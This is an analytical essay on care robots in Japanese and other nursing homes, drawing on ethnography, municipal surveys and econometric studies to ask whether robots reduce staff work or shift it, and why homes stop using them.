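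Staff eventually took the more cautious view. They decided to monitor Paro carefully and limit residents' time with it, and they often put it out of reach. Strong reactions like Ito's seem fairly common among people with advanced dementia who use Paro, according to Wright's 2019 article. He cites an earlier case in which a home had to reorganise its work routines so that staff could watch residents more closely.

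If a resident becomes attached to a robot that the home has borrowed for a six-week trial, she will lose it when the trial ends, whether or not the attachment was good for her.

### Pepper

Sakura used Pepper to lead recreational exercise. Staff wheeled it to the front of a large room, where it announced the session, played music and demonstrated upper-body movements for residents to copy. The exercises came from a commercial program based on a well-known recreation specialist's routine. The World Economic Forum reported that about 500 Japanese care homes were using Pepper for games, exercise and simple conversation by 2018.

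At Sakura, the residents were interested in Pepper, but most did not do the exercises. Pepper is only about four feet tall, so people at the back could not see its movements properly, and its high-pitched Japanese voice was hard for them to hear. Staff also had to explain every day what Pepper was. To make the sessions work, a care worker stood next to the robot, copied its movements and repeated what it said.

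This made the exercise session work, but Pepper no longer saved labour. A care worker could have led the same exercises without Pepper, and now also had to bring the robot in, set it up and deal with its faults. Pepper needed Wi-Fi, which Sakura barely had, and the robot sometimes broke down or did not work as expected. Someone who counted only the sessions Pepper led would have missed these problems and the extra work.

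Pepper's most advertised ability made little difference. SoftBank marketed the robot as able to read people's emotions from their faces, but Wright says that setting this up took a lot of work and that most commercial applications never used it. The trial model also lacked a simpler function that Sakura wanted, the ability to choose which songs Pepper sang. Singing was an important part of life there, with frequent karaoke, weekly music therapy and visits from a volunteer chorus, and the management was keen for Pepper to sing local songs or the national anthem.

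Staff did enjoy having Pepper around, so it was not rejected as Hug was. Other homes had these difficulties too. A manager at SoftBank's robotics division acknowledged in 2018 that some care workers found Pepper hard to set up and wanted it to obey voice commands and move around independently. In 2026, a Taipei Times columnist described an exercise class with the same arrangement as Sakura's.

### The work that robots added

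Each robot took over part of a task and created other, related tasks. The table lists what Wright reports, with the workarounds staff used.

| Robot | Work it was meant to take over | Work it added | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | Lifting residents by hand | Fetching it for each lift, positioning the resident on it, returning it to storage | None that lasted |
| Paro | Some of the work of keeping residents company | Watching who had it, limiting their time with it, dealing with attachment and damage | Moving it to another table or putting it out of reach |
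| Pepper | Leading exercise sessions | Wheeling it in, explaining it every day, rebooting it and working out what was wrong | A care worker copied its movements and repeated its words |

Staff also had to clean, charge, maintain and update the robots. The engineers, who saw care as a series of tasks, did not always regard these jobs as work.

Sakura's staff were already running between rooms to answer call bells. Wright says losing even a few minutes per hour noticeably changed how they interacted with residents. He concludes in his 2019 article that the robots "displaced rather than replaced" human labour, because staff spent less time on conversation and touch and more time looking after machines.

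He also argues that the robots made the work less skilled, and Pepper is his clearest example. Leading an exercise class involves noticing who is tired, joking with people and drawing in reluctant participants. Once the care worker's job was to imitate Pepper, repeating movements and phrases replaced much of this.

The argument is less convincing for Paro. Wright suggests that the seal could replace conversation, because a care worker could hand it to a resident and leave. But by his own account, staff at Sakura found that they could not safely do this. Deciding whether Ito's tears showed comfort or distress took at least as much judgement as an ordinary chat. Paro might make care less skilled in a home where staff did not watch residents use it, but at Sakura it seems mainly to have added a difficult responsibility.

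When the care workers learned what the robots cost, they asked why the money could not go towards better pay. Wright suggests that robots would make financial sense only in much larger homes, where less skilled and worse-paid staff looked after more residents. Some of these workers might be migrants who spoke little Japanese, since a machine that reduced care to physical tasks would also reduce the need to talk. He presents this as a hypothesis, which could not be tested directly at Sakura because the home gave the robots up.

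Sakura was open to other technology. The staff already used iPads for records and notes, and the home later bought robotic vacuum cleaners. According to Wright, the vacuum cleaners were acceptable because they did a job that care workers did not want. Cleaning a floor also involves no contact with residents, so neither workers nor residents lost anything they valued when a machine took over. Lifting was different because care workers wanted to avoid the pain but keep the contact. Sakura's staff might have named lifting as a need in a survey like the health ministry's in 2011 and still refused a lifting robot.

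### Did Paro help Ito?

Hundt accepts most of Wright's criticisms of care robots but thinks the book describes how residents behaved without exploring how they saw the situation. Almost everyone in a home like Sakura is disabled, and Hundt argues that research there should follow the disability movement's principle of "Nothing About Us Without Us".

Ito is the main example. Staff who disliked her attachment to Paro assumed she should spend more time with people. But a shared living room can be noisy, bright and tiring, particularly for someone with dementia. Ito may have wanted to get away, and Paro may have given her comfort and an acceptable reason to leave. Hundt cites hospital research in which people with dementia found Paro calming and companionable, and in which it helped them connect with others.

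Hundt also raises the possibility that a resident like Ito might have undiagnosed autism. In that case, an intense interest in one object could be a normal source of relief, and pressure to socialise could be exhausting. Taking Paro away might then deny her something that helps and add to the stress she was trying to escape.

None of this shows that Paro was good for Ito. Hundt never met her, and warns that the discussion of autism might not apply to any particular resident in the book. The hospital patients were other people in a different setting. And if Ito would not eat or sleep without the robot, staff had reason to worry whatever her motives were, since a flat battery could have meant a missed meal. But the staff who thought Paro was harming her were also guessing. Her behaviour fitted either explanation, and Hundt complains that the book did not consider the more favourable one seriously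 enough.

Other evidence from Sakura supports the complaint. Allison notes that some residents did not mind the robots or welcomed them, particularly Paro, and that the objections came mainly from staff. On a smaller scale, the residents who said Hug was fine also had little effect on the outcome. Staff may have been right to be cautious, since a resident who depends on them might be reluctant to complain. Even so, a resident's discomfort counted as a reason to stop using a robot, and another resident's enjoyment did little to offset it.

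The director's test had a similar bias. He judged the robots by whether they saved staff time, and by that measure Paro failed. But the most plausible benefit of a therapeutic seal is that it comforts the person holding it. If Paro had made Ito's last years happier but needed ten minutes of supervision a day, it would still have failed. The director may well have been right that the home didn't have enough staff to spare those ten minutes, but that wouldn't show that Paro was bad for residents.

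Hundt does not conclude that Sakura should have kept Paro. Paro is expensive, it can add to staff workload and raise infection concerns, and some people find it stigmatising. Hundt wants researchers to compare robots with alternatives that involve no robot. For Ito, these might have included a quieter place to sit or, because she was fond of animals, visits from a real animal.

Finding out what she wanted would have been difficult but not hopeless. *The Woman with the Dog* (Felding, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes five months of fieldwork in a Danish nursing home where every resident had dementia. Felding got to know the residents, watched their gestures and expressions, and helped them fill in missing words. She asked for their consent again almost every day and looked out for signs of distress. Some interviews made sense to her at the time but were partly incomprehensible in transcript.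 A researcher who relied on words alone might have concluded that these residents had nothing to say about the robots.

Felding had expected to observe staff and residents using robotic pets, but she found none in use. Experienced staff helped her find them in residents' wardrobes, an attic storeroom and a locked office. After 11 days of fieldwork over seven weeks, she began to carry a robotic cat or dog herself, and residents came to know her as the cat lady or the woman with the dog. One resident, Petra, seemed to care for the dog as a living animal. She asked whether it needed to pee, helped it stand up and wondered if it had fallen asleep. A moment later she seemed to notice that it was a manufactured object, remarking that there must be something stiff inside "that doll".

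These conversations are encouraging about what robotic pets can offer, but they also support Wright's point about labour. Felding had time to sit with residents, and the staff did not. The researchers conclude that the pets stop being used when people stop looking after them. Petra enjoyed the robot together with an attentive person, and a home that bought only the robot would not get the same result.

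### How far the findings extend

Sakura is one home, so we can't tell from Wright's account how often robots add work elsewhere, or how much. "A few minutes per hour" was an illustration, not the result of timing staff with and without each machine. Six weeks is also a short trial. With more practice, care workers might have become quicker, and a home that owned its robots might have found better places to store them or improved its Wi-Fi. But a longer trial might also have made matters worse, since some of the early interest in Pepper and Paro could have been due to novelty.

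The choice of robots also limits the conclusions. Paro and Pepper are both communication robots, which few Japanese homes have, and none of the three was a monitoring robot, the most common type. A bed sensor does not block a corridor or need someone to copy its movements, although it may create extra work in other ways. When Marx asked about care technology, Wright declined to give a blanket verdict and said that software that predicts falls, for example, might be useful.

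The fieldwork does show how extra work can arise, which is difficult to learn from a questionnaire. A manager could truthfully report that the home uses a Pepper for daily exercise without mentioning the care worker next to it. Wright could see that worker and compare the session with the ones staff had run before.

Sakura does not seem to have been unusual. Wright also interviewed managers and staff at several other Japanese homes with care robots, as well as people from robotics companies. He found substantial evidence that staff and residents had largely stopped using the robots within a few months. The interviews were not a representative sample, but unlike Sakura, these homes had paid for their robots and so had a financial reason to make them work.

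Sakura's staff appealed to ideals they saw as important in Japan, such as caring with one's own hands and respecting elders. But the anthropologist Shawn Bender, who followed Paro to Denmark and the HAL exoskeleton to Germany, found some of the earliest and most energetic users of Japanese care robots outside Japan, so the outcome at Sakura should not be attributed to something peculiar to that country. Bender told Seaver (2025), in *Shawn Bender on his book, Feeling Machines*, that one of the strongest influences on whether a place adopted a technology was whether insurance helped pay for it. A study of one home could not have detected this, because everyone at Sakura worked under the same insurance system.

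## Why do nursing homes stop using robots?

Sakura's director could return the three borrowed robots when the trial ended. A home that has bought a robot may instead put it in a cupboard, and most Japanese statistics would still count the robot as adopted.

### Buying, owning and using a robot

Suppose a nursing home buys ten bed sensors. A year later it still owns all ten, but staff use only six every night, and after five years they use two. The home would still truthfully answer yes if an official asked each year whether it had introduced monitoring robots.

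Many Japanese surveys include a similar question. The table compares three national surveys by the health ministry with local surveys by Fukuoka and Shiga Prefectures. It also includes a scheme in which Okayama City lent robots free to 46 care services for three months, which the city describes in *岡山市介護ロボット普及推進事業 報告書* (2023).

| Survey | What the published figures measure |
|---|---|
| National, 2018 | How homes paid for their robots, which types they owned, and what problems they had |
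| National, 2022 | Which types homes owned, and how often they used monitoring devices |
| National, 2025 | Which types homes had brought in |
| Fukuoka, 2025 | Whether services had introduced robots (18.6% had, and another 8.9% had partly done so) |
| Okayama, 2022–23 | Opinions and use during a three-month loan |
| Shiga, 2024 | Opinions of services that had received a subsidy since April 2021 |

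None of these figures measures how many buyers still use their robots several years later. The best national figure on regular use comes from the health ministry's 2022 survey and covers only monitoring devices. Homes gave 1,220 answers, one for each kind of monitoring device they had. They used the device almost every day in 91.1% of cases and once a week or less in 3.8%, and they left the question blank in 4.5%. Even if every blank answer was for a device that the home hardly used, the hardly used share would be only 8.3%.

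That is encouraging, but the ministry asked only homes that reported having a monitoring device, so the figure leaves out any home that had given up on its sensors and thrown them away. Homes also answered for each kind of device rather than each unit, so the home using six of its ten sensors could truthfully answer "almost every day".

Homes that use a device regularly can also use only a few of its functions. In the health ministry's full report, 34.2% of the whole sample had monitoring devices, but among residential services that took residents to the toilet as needed at night, only 14.7% used sensor alerts to decide when to go. Some homes may have had no reason to use their sensors this way, but others were probably using an expensive device only as a bed alarm.

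The ministry's summary gives no usage figures for transfer, mobility or communication robots, so these surveys do not yield a national abandonment rate. Less precise evidence suggests that disuse is a problem. Mibu, Mori and colleagues surveyed every special nursing home in Tokyo in about 2017 and concluded, in *介護老人福祉施設における介護ロボットの導入に関する調査研究*, that robots were in practical use less than they had expected. Adachi, Yamauchi and colleagues (2024), in *Examples of utilizing technology to improve the quality of nursing care*, write that it has become clear in recent years that homes introduce technology without using it effectively. Managers interviewed by Wright also described robots falling out of use within months.

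Government trials have not run long enough to establish why nursing homes stop using robots. The health ministry tested monitoring devices in 155 homes between 2020 and 2023, but researchers took the final measurements only two or three months after installation (Japan Research Institute, 2025, *ロボット介護機器の社会実装に向けたエビデンス基盤構築のための調査*).

### Why staff put devices away

Setup time is a particular problem with transfer robots that staff wear. In the health ministry's 2018 survey, 71.4% of the 245 homes that had them said the robots took time to prepare and put away, and 44.5% saw no benefit or expected none. Among the 893 homes with monitoring devices, the figures were 5.0% and 6.7%.

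One device that Okayama lent out was the Darwin Hakoberude, a lifting aid that staff wear. A worker wrote that it took a long time to put on and was hard on staff in the summer heat. Its metal fittings also hit residents during care, and in the end nobody used it. Another worker in the same scheme said it eased the load on their back and made the job easier. In the 2018 survey, 57.5% of staff who used wearable devices reported less physical strain, so the devices often worked as intended. But care workers rarely lift people for an hour at a stretch. A third worker in Okayama said their tasks were too varied to keep a device on all the time, and taking it off meant a slow process of fitting it again later.

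Poor fit can also make a device unusable. One Okayama worker could not leave a device permanently in place because its power cable got in the way of walking frames and wheelchairs. A device can also stop suiting a resident when their needs change. One home had put a Nemuri Scan sensor under the foam mattress of a resident at risk of pressure sores. When the resident's condition got worse, staff switched to an air mattress. The sensor did not work properly with the home's air mattresses, so they stopped using it.

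The use of a device often depends on one or two keen staff members. Workers in Okayama reported that only some of them could change the settings, and that colleagues who "don't really understand it" were hard to persuade to take part. One wrote that interested staff used the devices actively, while others were content with the old routine because the devices clearly added work without an obvious benefit.

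Some robots probably fall out of use because the employee who championed them leaves. This is partly an inference from staff turnover, since none of the Okayama comments describes such a case. The average care service loses 4.9 of about 32 employees a year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, a home with one trained person would have a 39% chance of losing them within three years. With two trained people, the chance of losing both would be about 15%. Training newcomers would reduce the risk, but only 25.1% of the 1,153 residential services that answered the 2022 survey's question about training had trained their staff in robots or other digital technology during the previous year. One home that the ministry's researchers interviewed had hired a former teacher to train colleagues on its devices.

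The evidence on running costs consists mostly of worries. Three respondents in Okayama said that long-term care insurance does not pay for Nemuri Scan, and feared that a home might install it and then be unable to afford to keep using it. In the 2018 survey, 24.9% of homes with wearable transfer devices and 29.2% of those with communication robots found maintenance burdensome. These answers do not show how many homes gave up a working robot because of upkeep.

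### What happened to Pepper

A supplier can also withdraw a product, as SoftBank did with Pepper, but not every home that owned one stopped using it. In April 2026, Catherine Thorbecke described in the Taipei Times a Pepper that could still run an exercise class after a reboot, with a human handler doing the same movements. It needed the same help that Sakura's staff had given Pepper years earlier.

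Care homes had trouble with Pepper before SoftBank withdrew it, so the withdrawal did not take a useful robot away from them. Disappointed customers may have contributed to SoftBank's decision, which the column does not explain.

Some newer companion robots could be more vulnerable than Pepper to the loss of their manufacturer's support. Thorbecke reports that South Korean welfare programmes have distributed 14,000 Hyodol dolls, which use ChatGPT to talk with older people. An old Pepper can apparently still run an exercise class after a restart, but a doll that relies on an outside company's language model could suddenly lose its ability to hold a conversation if the manufacturer closed or stopped paying for the service. The distribution figure also doesn't measure how many people still talk to their dolls.

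### Subsidies for buying, bills for keeping

In the year to March 2024, Osaka Prefecture subsidised the purchase or lease of care robots. The eligible costs included much of what a home needs to start using a robot, but little of what it needs afterwards.

| What a home needs | Could it claim the cost? |
|---|---|
| The robot itself, bought or leased | Yes, but only costs up to 31 March 2024 |
| Wi-Fi for monitoring devices | Yes, including cabling and routers |
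| Software linking monitoring data to care records | Yes |
| Initial set-up of the robot | No |
| Phones, tablets or screens on which staff see alerts | No |
| Maintenance, insurance and technical support | No |
| Monthly internet charges | No |
| Staff time for training and for changing routines | Not on the list |

The prefecture had understood that a monitoring device is useless in a building with bad Wi-Fi, which is a common problem. But most of the other causes of disuse involve costs that the home had to pay itself. A home that is unsure about a robot would also do well to lease it and return it if it doesn't work out, but under Osaka's rules, a home that signed a lease in January could claim for only three months of it.

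Subsidies that cover purchases but not repairs can make it cheaper for a home to replace a broken robot than to fix it. Suppose a new robot costs 300,000 yen and the prefecture pays half, so the home pays 150,000. After a few years the robot breaks down, and a repair would cost 160,000 yen, with no subsidy. If the home can get a second subsidy, it saves 10,000 yen by buying a new robot instead. The home and the prefecture together would then spend 140,000 yen more than the repair would have cost.

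Officials have reasons to subsidize purchases but not support contracts, as Osaka did. A purchase is a single payment that they can check against an invoice, while support contracts would tie up the budget for years. Homes can also get public help with using robots outside the purchase subsidies. The Japan Research Institute lists advice centres, funded by the health ministry and the prefectures, that help homes choose devices and learn to use them. Adachi and colleagues describe a national project, begun in fiscal 2020, in which outside experts support homes throughout the process. Such help could keep a device in use when the problem is a lack of know-how, but it would not pay for a service contract.

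A subsidy seems riskier when the care staff who will have to use the robot haven't asked for it. In the 2018 survey, 66.9% of homes with worn transfer devices and 63.8% of homes with monitoring devices said that a subsidy had prompted them to adopt the device, yet the monitoring devices seem to stay in use. Requests from care staff had prompted adoption in 32.1% of homes with monitoring devices, but in only 14.7% of homes with worn ones. Monitoring devices are also easier to use, so this difference doesn't prove that staff choose better than directors do.

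Homes also seem to have given little thought to what a robot should change for a particular resident. In Okayama's scheme, staff chose residents for each device and recorded how they fared. The city asked whether homes had changed those residents' care plans in preparation, and none had.

### The satisfied buyers of Shiga

Reports to Shiga Prefecture suggest that most buyers are pleased with their robots. The prefecture collected the reports online between 18 March and 30 April 2024 from services that had received robot subsidies in the previous three fiscal years, and 116 replied. About 83% felt the robots had made work more efficient, and about 98% wanted to introduce more. Respondents also reported less physical strain and stress, and more time to spare.

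These respondents had had their robots for up to three years, far longer than staff do in the usual trials. They had also chosen the devices and paid part of the cost. Nearly every buyer wanted more, which would be odd if most of the robots had gone unused.

However, they were reporting to the organisation that had paid for the robots and might pay for the next ones. The replies were not anonymous. One form the prefecture published names the operator of a 40-bed nursing home, its town and the monitoring devices it had bought in March 2022. A manager who had left those devices unused would have had to say so in public. The published summary also doesn't give the number of services that failed to reply, and services that had stopped using their robots had less reason to respond.

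If 83% of respondents saw a gain in efficiency and 98% wanted more robots, at least 15% wanted more robots without reporting that gain. Some of them may have valued other benefits, such as less stress at night. Others may have hoped for better devices or told the prefecture what they thought it wanted to hear. But about one in six respondents did not report a gain in efficiency, so respondents were not simply giving the most flattering answer to every question.

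Care workers in Okayama were less enthusiastic than the organisations in Shiga. After the three-month loans, 60.8% of the 293 workers who took part wanted to use care robots in future, 16.4% did not, and most of the rest were unsure. The comparison is rough, because Okayama asked individual workers about devices from a list the city had drawn up, while the Shiga responses came from organisations that had chosen their own. Even so, a manager may want more robots when a substantial minority of the staff do not.

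The 83% figure is probably a fair measure of the responding managers' satisfaction, but it is weaker evidence about all subsidised buyers. The 98% figure mainly shows that services would welcome further subsidies.

### Reminders in the Netherlands, video calls in Canada

Researchers outside Japan have looked more directly at whether people keep using a robot, though over short periods. Steins, Huijnen and colleagues (2025), in *Health Care Professionals' Experiences Regarding Facilitators of and Barriers to Sustained Use*, followed a small stationary robot called Ivy in six Dutch care organisations. The setting was disability care rather than eldercare, and the 19 clients had moderate to severe intellectual disabilities and needed round-the-clock care or supervision.

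Ivy speaks reminders and messages that staff have written and scheduled through a website. It can remind someone to take medicine, guide them through a morning routine or tell a joke when they touch the screen. It does not respond to speech or make decisions, so it is useful only if somebody keeps its schedule up to date.

After two months, 12 of the 19 clients were still using the robot. Staff said it gave these clients more structure and independence, and some clients liked that its reminders didn't seem judgmental. It also saved staff from repeating the same instructions. Use tended to stop when a client's needs were complex or unpredictable, when staff lacked time to program the robot, or when the surroundings were unsettled. Digital skills, training and a reliable connection also affected whether clients kept using it.

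Steins and colleagues call this "sustained use", and argue that two months was long enough for the novelty to wear off because each client would have had 300 to 900 interactions with Ivy by then. That may be true for clients, but two months is too short to test what happens when a trained employee leaves or a support contract comes up for renewal. The sample was also so small that if two more clients had stopped, the rate would have fallen from 63% to 53%. The researchers interviewed only professionals, since most clients would have struggled with a long interview, so "success" partly means that staff thought the robot was worth their time.

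*Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes* (Ren, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes Double, a robot that needed much less work from staff. Double is a screen on wheels that relatives can use for video calls and steer around the room. In four Canadian care homes, it stayed in a resident's room for two to 12 months. Relatives could call whenever they liked, and the resident did not have to press anything. Staff mainly had to keep it clean, charged and online.

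In a hospital dementia unit in the same study, staff kept Double at the nursing station. They took it to the patient's room ten minutes before each call and brought it back afterwards. The same kind of fetching and returning helped turn Sakura's staff against Hug. The same robot can therefore create more or less work depending on where a home keeps it.

The 22 staff in Ren and colleagues' study named many obstacles, including the robot's weight, problems with charging and Wi-Fi, lack of space and a lack of technical support. They relied on self-motivated colleagues and the researchers for training and help. The researchers also checked in regularly, trained relatives and answered questions. Without them, a home would have to do much of this itself or pay for it. The study examined what staff thought helped or hindered the robot's use, so its findings don't show whether the homes could have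 kept using it without the researchers' support.

Ivy needed someone to program it, Double needed someone to keep it charged and connected, and the robotic pets that Felding found in Danish wardrobes needed someone to sit with the resident. Before buying a robot, a home can estimate this work and ask who will do it when the most enthusiastic employee is away.

### When is stopping the right decision?

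Once a home has bought a robot, it cannot recover the money by using it, so it should keep the robot only if the good it does justifies the work it still requires. By that standard, the home that removed the Nemuri Scan was right, because the resident needed the air mattress more than the sensor. The workers who gave up the Hakoberude were probably right too, since its fittings were hitting residents. Giving it up made residents safer, but staff went back to lifting without it. Unless the home did something else about back strain, dropping a badly chosen device left staff with the problem it was supposed to solve.

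Stopping is a failure when the robot was helping someone and the home could reasonably have kept using it. For example, it would be a failure if a Dutch client liked Ivy's reminders but lost them because nobody had time to program new ones. It would not be a failure if a client's days were too unpredictable for scheduled reminders, though both clients would be counted among the seven who stopped. In Okayama, one worker wrote, apparently about the time after a device was gone, that things went back to how they had been and that extra visits to rooms at night made the work harder. That home may have been better off keeping the device.

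Homes may also keep using robots that don't help. A Pepper robot that needs a handler at every class would count as a success in any survey of whether homes still use their robots, but it is worth the trouble only if residents enjoy the class more with Pepper than they would with the handler alone. If a prefecture paid homes for every robot still in use after three years, some homes would turn theirs on only for inspections.

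A short record of each decision to stop using a robot would be more useful than a retention target. It could include who made the decision, what went wrong, what the resident seemed to want and what the home did instead. Okayama's comment sheets already contain some of this. The robots there were on loan, so homes could learn that a device was wrong for them before buying it.

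## Do robots reduce staff work or move it?

At Sakura, three robots gave care workers extra tasks and saved too little time to be worth keeping. Economists who compared hundreds of Japanese nursing homes found that homes with robots employed more people and had less trouble retaining them. Both findings could be right. Wright observed how staff spent their time, while the economists counted employees, and a robot can make a job easier to stay in even if it makes some tasks slower.

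### Comparing 857 nursing homes

Eggleston and colleagues analysed 857 nursing homes from a 2017 survey by the Care Work Foundation, which questions a random sample of Japanese care services every year. The 223 homes with at least one robot averaged 48 care workers, compared with 40 in homes without robots. They also had more residents with severe needs, and 59% had tried to keep staff by improving wages, compared with 45% of the others. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found that homes with robots had about 3% to 8% more staff, depending on the occupation and type of contract. Most of these estimates were too imprecise to rule out no difference.

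Adjustment accounts only for measured differences. A home in a town with few job-seekers might buy robots because it cannot fill its vacancies. It would then have robots and few staff, so a simple comparison would wrongly suggest that the robots had reduced its staffing.

To get around this problem, economists look for an "instrument", something that makes a home more likely to buy a robot but affects its staffing in no other way. Eggleston and colleagues used the number of robots per nursing home that each prefecture planned to subsidise in 2017, which ranged from zero to slightly more than one. Similar homes in different prefectures could therefore face different prices for the same robot. *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an account of the study from Shorenstein APARC, the Stanford centre where Eggleston works, calls this a "geographic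 nudge".

The published estimates show how the method works. Compare a prefecture that planned one subsidised robot for every two homes with a prefecture that planned none. Homes in the first were about 21 percentage points more likely to have a robot, and they had about 6% more care workers than otherwise similar homes in the second. If the subsidy affected staffing only through robots, the whole 6% must come from the 21 homes in every 100 that got a robot because of it. The effect on those homes is then

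6% ÷ 0.21 ≈ 28%

The table compares the results of the two methods. Regular employees have permanent contracts and usually work full time. Non-regular employees have more flexible contracts with fewer benefits, and many work part time.

| Difference in homes with robots | Simple comparison, adjusted | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| All care workers | 4% more | 28% more |
| All nurses | 7% more | 39% more |
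| All employees | 6% more | 26% more |
| Regular care workers | 3% more | 8% fewer (could be chance) |
| Non-regular care workers | 8% more | 106% more |
| Chance that the manager calls retention a problem | 2 points lower (could be chance) | 26 points lower |

The staffing figures are differences on a logarithmic scale, which the researchers read as percentages. That reading is accurate for small differences but understates large ones. With an exact conversion, the 28% becomes 32%, and the number of non-regular care workers nearly triples instead of doubling.

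### Why do the two estimates differ so much?

The average home in the sample had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about 12 more people. A typical subsidy was worth at most 100,000 yen per robot, enough to pay a care worker for about 100 hours. Robots bought with such subsidies seem unlikely to have led a home to hire 12 more people.

Eggleston and colleagues suggest that the simple comparison gives too low an estimate, because homes that struggled to recruit were more likely to buy robots. This is plausible, and the instrument is meant to remove that bias, but the estimate with the instrument could be too high.

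Dividing by 0.21 multiplies any other difference between prefectures by almost five. If 2 of the 6 percentage points in the example came from something other than robots, the estimated effect would fall from 28% to about 19%. Prefectures paid for the robots from a general fund for improving long-term care, so a prefecture that was generous with robots might also have done more to help homes recruit. The researchers accounted for whether each prefecture had subsidies for securing workers, but apparently not for their size. They also checked that prefectures with and without robot subsidies faced similar labour shortages, which makes it less likely that other differences distorted the estimate.

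The staffing estimates also compare homes by whether they had any robots, not by how many. If homes in prefectures with generous subsidies bought five bed sensors instead of one, the estimated effect of "having a robot" includes the effect of all five. The estimates also apply only to homes that bought robots because of the subsidy, which may have been unusually short of staff and had more to gain.

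The paper describes its instrument as a way to suggest causal effects that need further study, which is more cautious than Shorenstein APARC's claim that the method let the researchers "confidently isolate" the effects of robots. The retention result supports that caution. About a third of the homes called retention a problem, so the estimated fall of 26 points would nearly eliminate it. But given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from about 2 to 50 points, and the researchers found no statistically significant fall in actual staff turnover. It is reasonable to believe that robots made it somewhat easier to keep staff in 2017, but the study doesn't establish by how much.

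### More employees, but how many hours?

The survey did not record hours worked. Suppose a care worker who did 40 hours a week retires, and the home replaces them with two people who each do 20. The home has one more employee, but residents get the same number of hours. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that total staffing may not have changed if homes did this, and call the effect on hours per resident an open question.

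The study's estimates are compatible with such a swap. The estimated effect on the number of regular care workers is slightly negative, with a margin of error that ranges from about a quarter fewer to a sixth more. The homes' finances are another reason to suspect a swap. The state sets prices, most homes are nearly full, and the study found no significant effect on revenue growth. A home could hardly pay for 26% more employees out of the same income unless many of them worked short hours.

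Even a rise in hours would not show that the work had become lighter. If a robot created so much fetching, charging and explaining that a home had to hire someone to do it, employment would rise too. The retention result counts against this as the main explanation, since people are unlikely to stay longer in a job that has become more tiresome, but the extra work could still explain some of the increase.

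Eggleston and colleagues suggest that monitoring robots may also have made part-time work more practical. The Japan Nursing Association encourages part-time contracts as a way to reduce stress, so some workers probably wanted them. Others may have taken them because they couldn't get a permanent job with benefits. Wright predicted that robots would suit homes with less skilled and worse-paid staff, some of them migrants. Homes with robots were more likely to employ foreign workers (21% against 14%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers used the instrument, and wages were similar in homes with and without robots.

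### The surveys of 2020 and 2022

Three of the same economists, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, ran their own surveys of nursing homes in early 2020 and in 2022. They followed homes over time and asked which tasks the robots did as well as how many robots there were. *Labour Economics* published their 2024 working paper, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, in 2025.

The effects on staffing were much smaller. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, the economists report that a 10% increase in robots was associated with about 0.3% more care staff. The link was strongest for monitoring robots. The average home had 7.7 of these in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with 3% more care staff, or about 1.2 people. Employees also left at a lower rate as homes added robots.

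These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 28%, because buying a first robot may change a home more than buying eight extra sensors. Still, 1.2 extra people is easier to believe than 12. As in 2017, the growth was mainly among non-regular staff. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a policy institute's summary of the research, reports that the number of full-time care workers fell by 3% while overall employment rose. This again suggests homes were partly replacing full-time staff with people on shorter hours.

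The newer results are correlations, as Eggleston and colleagues note. Homes with more monitoring and transfer robots also had more residents and longer waiting lists. A successful, growing home might have bought sensors and hired staff at the same time, without either causing the other. Eggleston and colleagues controlled for the size of each home, which reduces this problem. But one survey was taken before the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic and the other after it, and the pandemic disrupted staffing.

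The task results are the most relevant to whether robots move work. Lee and colleagues asked about three tasks: communicating with residents, helping them move about, and transferring them. When a home acquired more robots of one type, robots did a larger share of the corresponding task. The researchers conclude that care workers shifted their effort to "human touch" tasks, which depend on personal contact.

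A robot's share of a task doesn't show what care workers do with any time it saves. Suppose a transfer robot's share of lifts rises from 10% to 20%. The staff might then spend longer talking to residents, or they might spend longer wheeling the robot between bedrooms, as they did with Hug. To find out which, someone has to follow the staff and time their work.

### Less effort, more minutes

In *The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain*, Jung, Jeong and Kwon (2024) measured time and muscle effort separately. Twenty-two South Korean caregivers, averaging 62 years old, performed four tasks with and without a robot. Skin sensors recorded how hard their shoulder, arm and back muscles worked, as a percentage of each person's maximum force. Because of Covid-19, the caregivers worked on models of patients in a mock care room.

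| Task and device | Minutes, without → with | Back-muscle effort, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer (electric mobile lift) | 4.5 → 14.7 | 43.8% → 12.4% |
| Toileting (device that washes and dries the person in bed) | 4.2 → 10.0 | 42.1% → 21.4% |
| Feeding (robotic arm) | 4.0 → 7.7 | 26.8% → 15.5% |
| Repositioning (motorised bed) | 3.0 → 3.0 | 34.4% → 27.3% |

The transfer robot reduced the effort on caregivers' backs by more than two thirds but tripled the time each transfer took. Caregivers also reported less pain when they used the robots for transfers, toileting and feeding. A caregiver with a bad back would call this a lighter workload, but a manager with 30 residents to get up before breakfast might not, because of the extra time.

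Multiplying effort by minutes gives a rough measure of the total demand on the back, assuming the muscles worked equally hard throughout. With the robot, this total falls by only about 9% for a transfer, and it rises by about 22% for toileting because the task takes so much longer. A robot can therefore reduce how hard the back works at any moment while increasing the total demand on it. Heavy loads probably matter more for injuries than the total does, so 15 minutes of light effort may well be better for a back than five minutes of hard effort.

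The times would probably improve with practice, since the caregivers were on their first visit to the mock care room and became faster at transfers and toileting over three attempts. But the tasks could take longer in a real care home, where residents, unlike the model patient, may resist, panic or slide off a sling, and wheelchairs may crowd the corridors. The study also does not separate hands-on work from time spent waiting for a machine to finish. Caregivers might find a four-minute wait a nuisance or use it to chat with the resident.

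These times are too long for a busy home to use a robot for every lift, so homes that keep transfer robots have to use them selectively. A study of two such homes shows how they do this.

Kato, Yoshimi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots*, studied two Japanese special nursing homes that had used wearable transfer robots daily for more than two years. One used the Muscle Suit, which has air-powered artificial muscles, and the other used a lower-back version of HAL. Observers followed care workers through day shifts and recorded once a minute what they were doing and whether they were wearing a robot.

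Staff wore the robots for 9% of total working time in the first home and 11% in the second. They put them on mainly in the morning, when many residents needed lifting or help with the toilet in quick succession. The homes decided in advance who would wear a robot and when, so nobody had to put one on for a single lift. Upkeep took about five minutes a day. Staff still did more than half of all transfers without a robot, largely because they shared the robots with colleagues.

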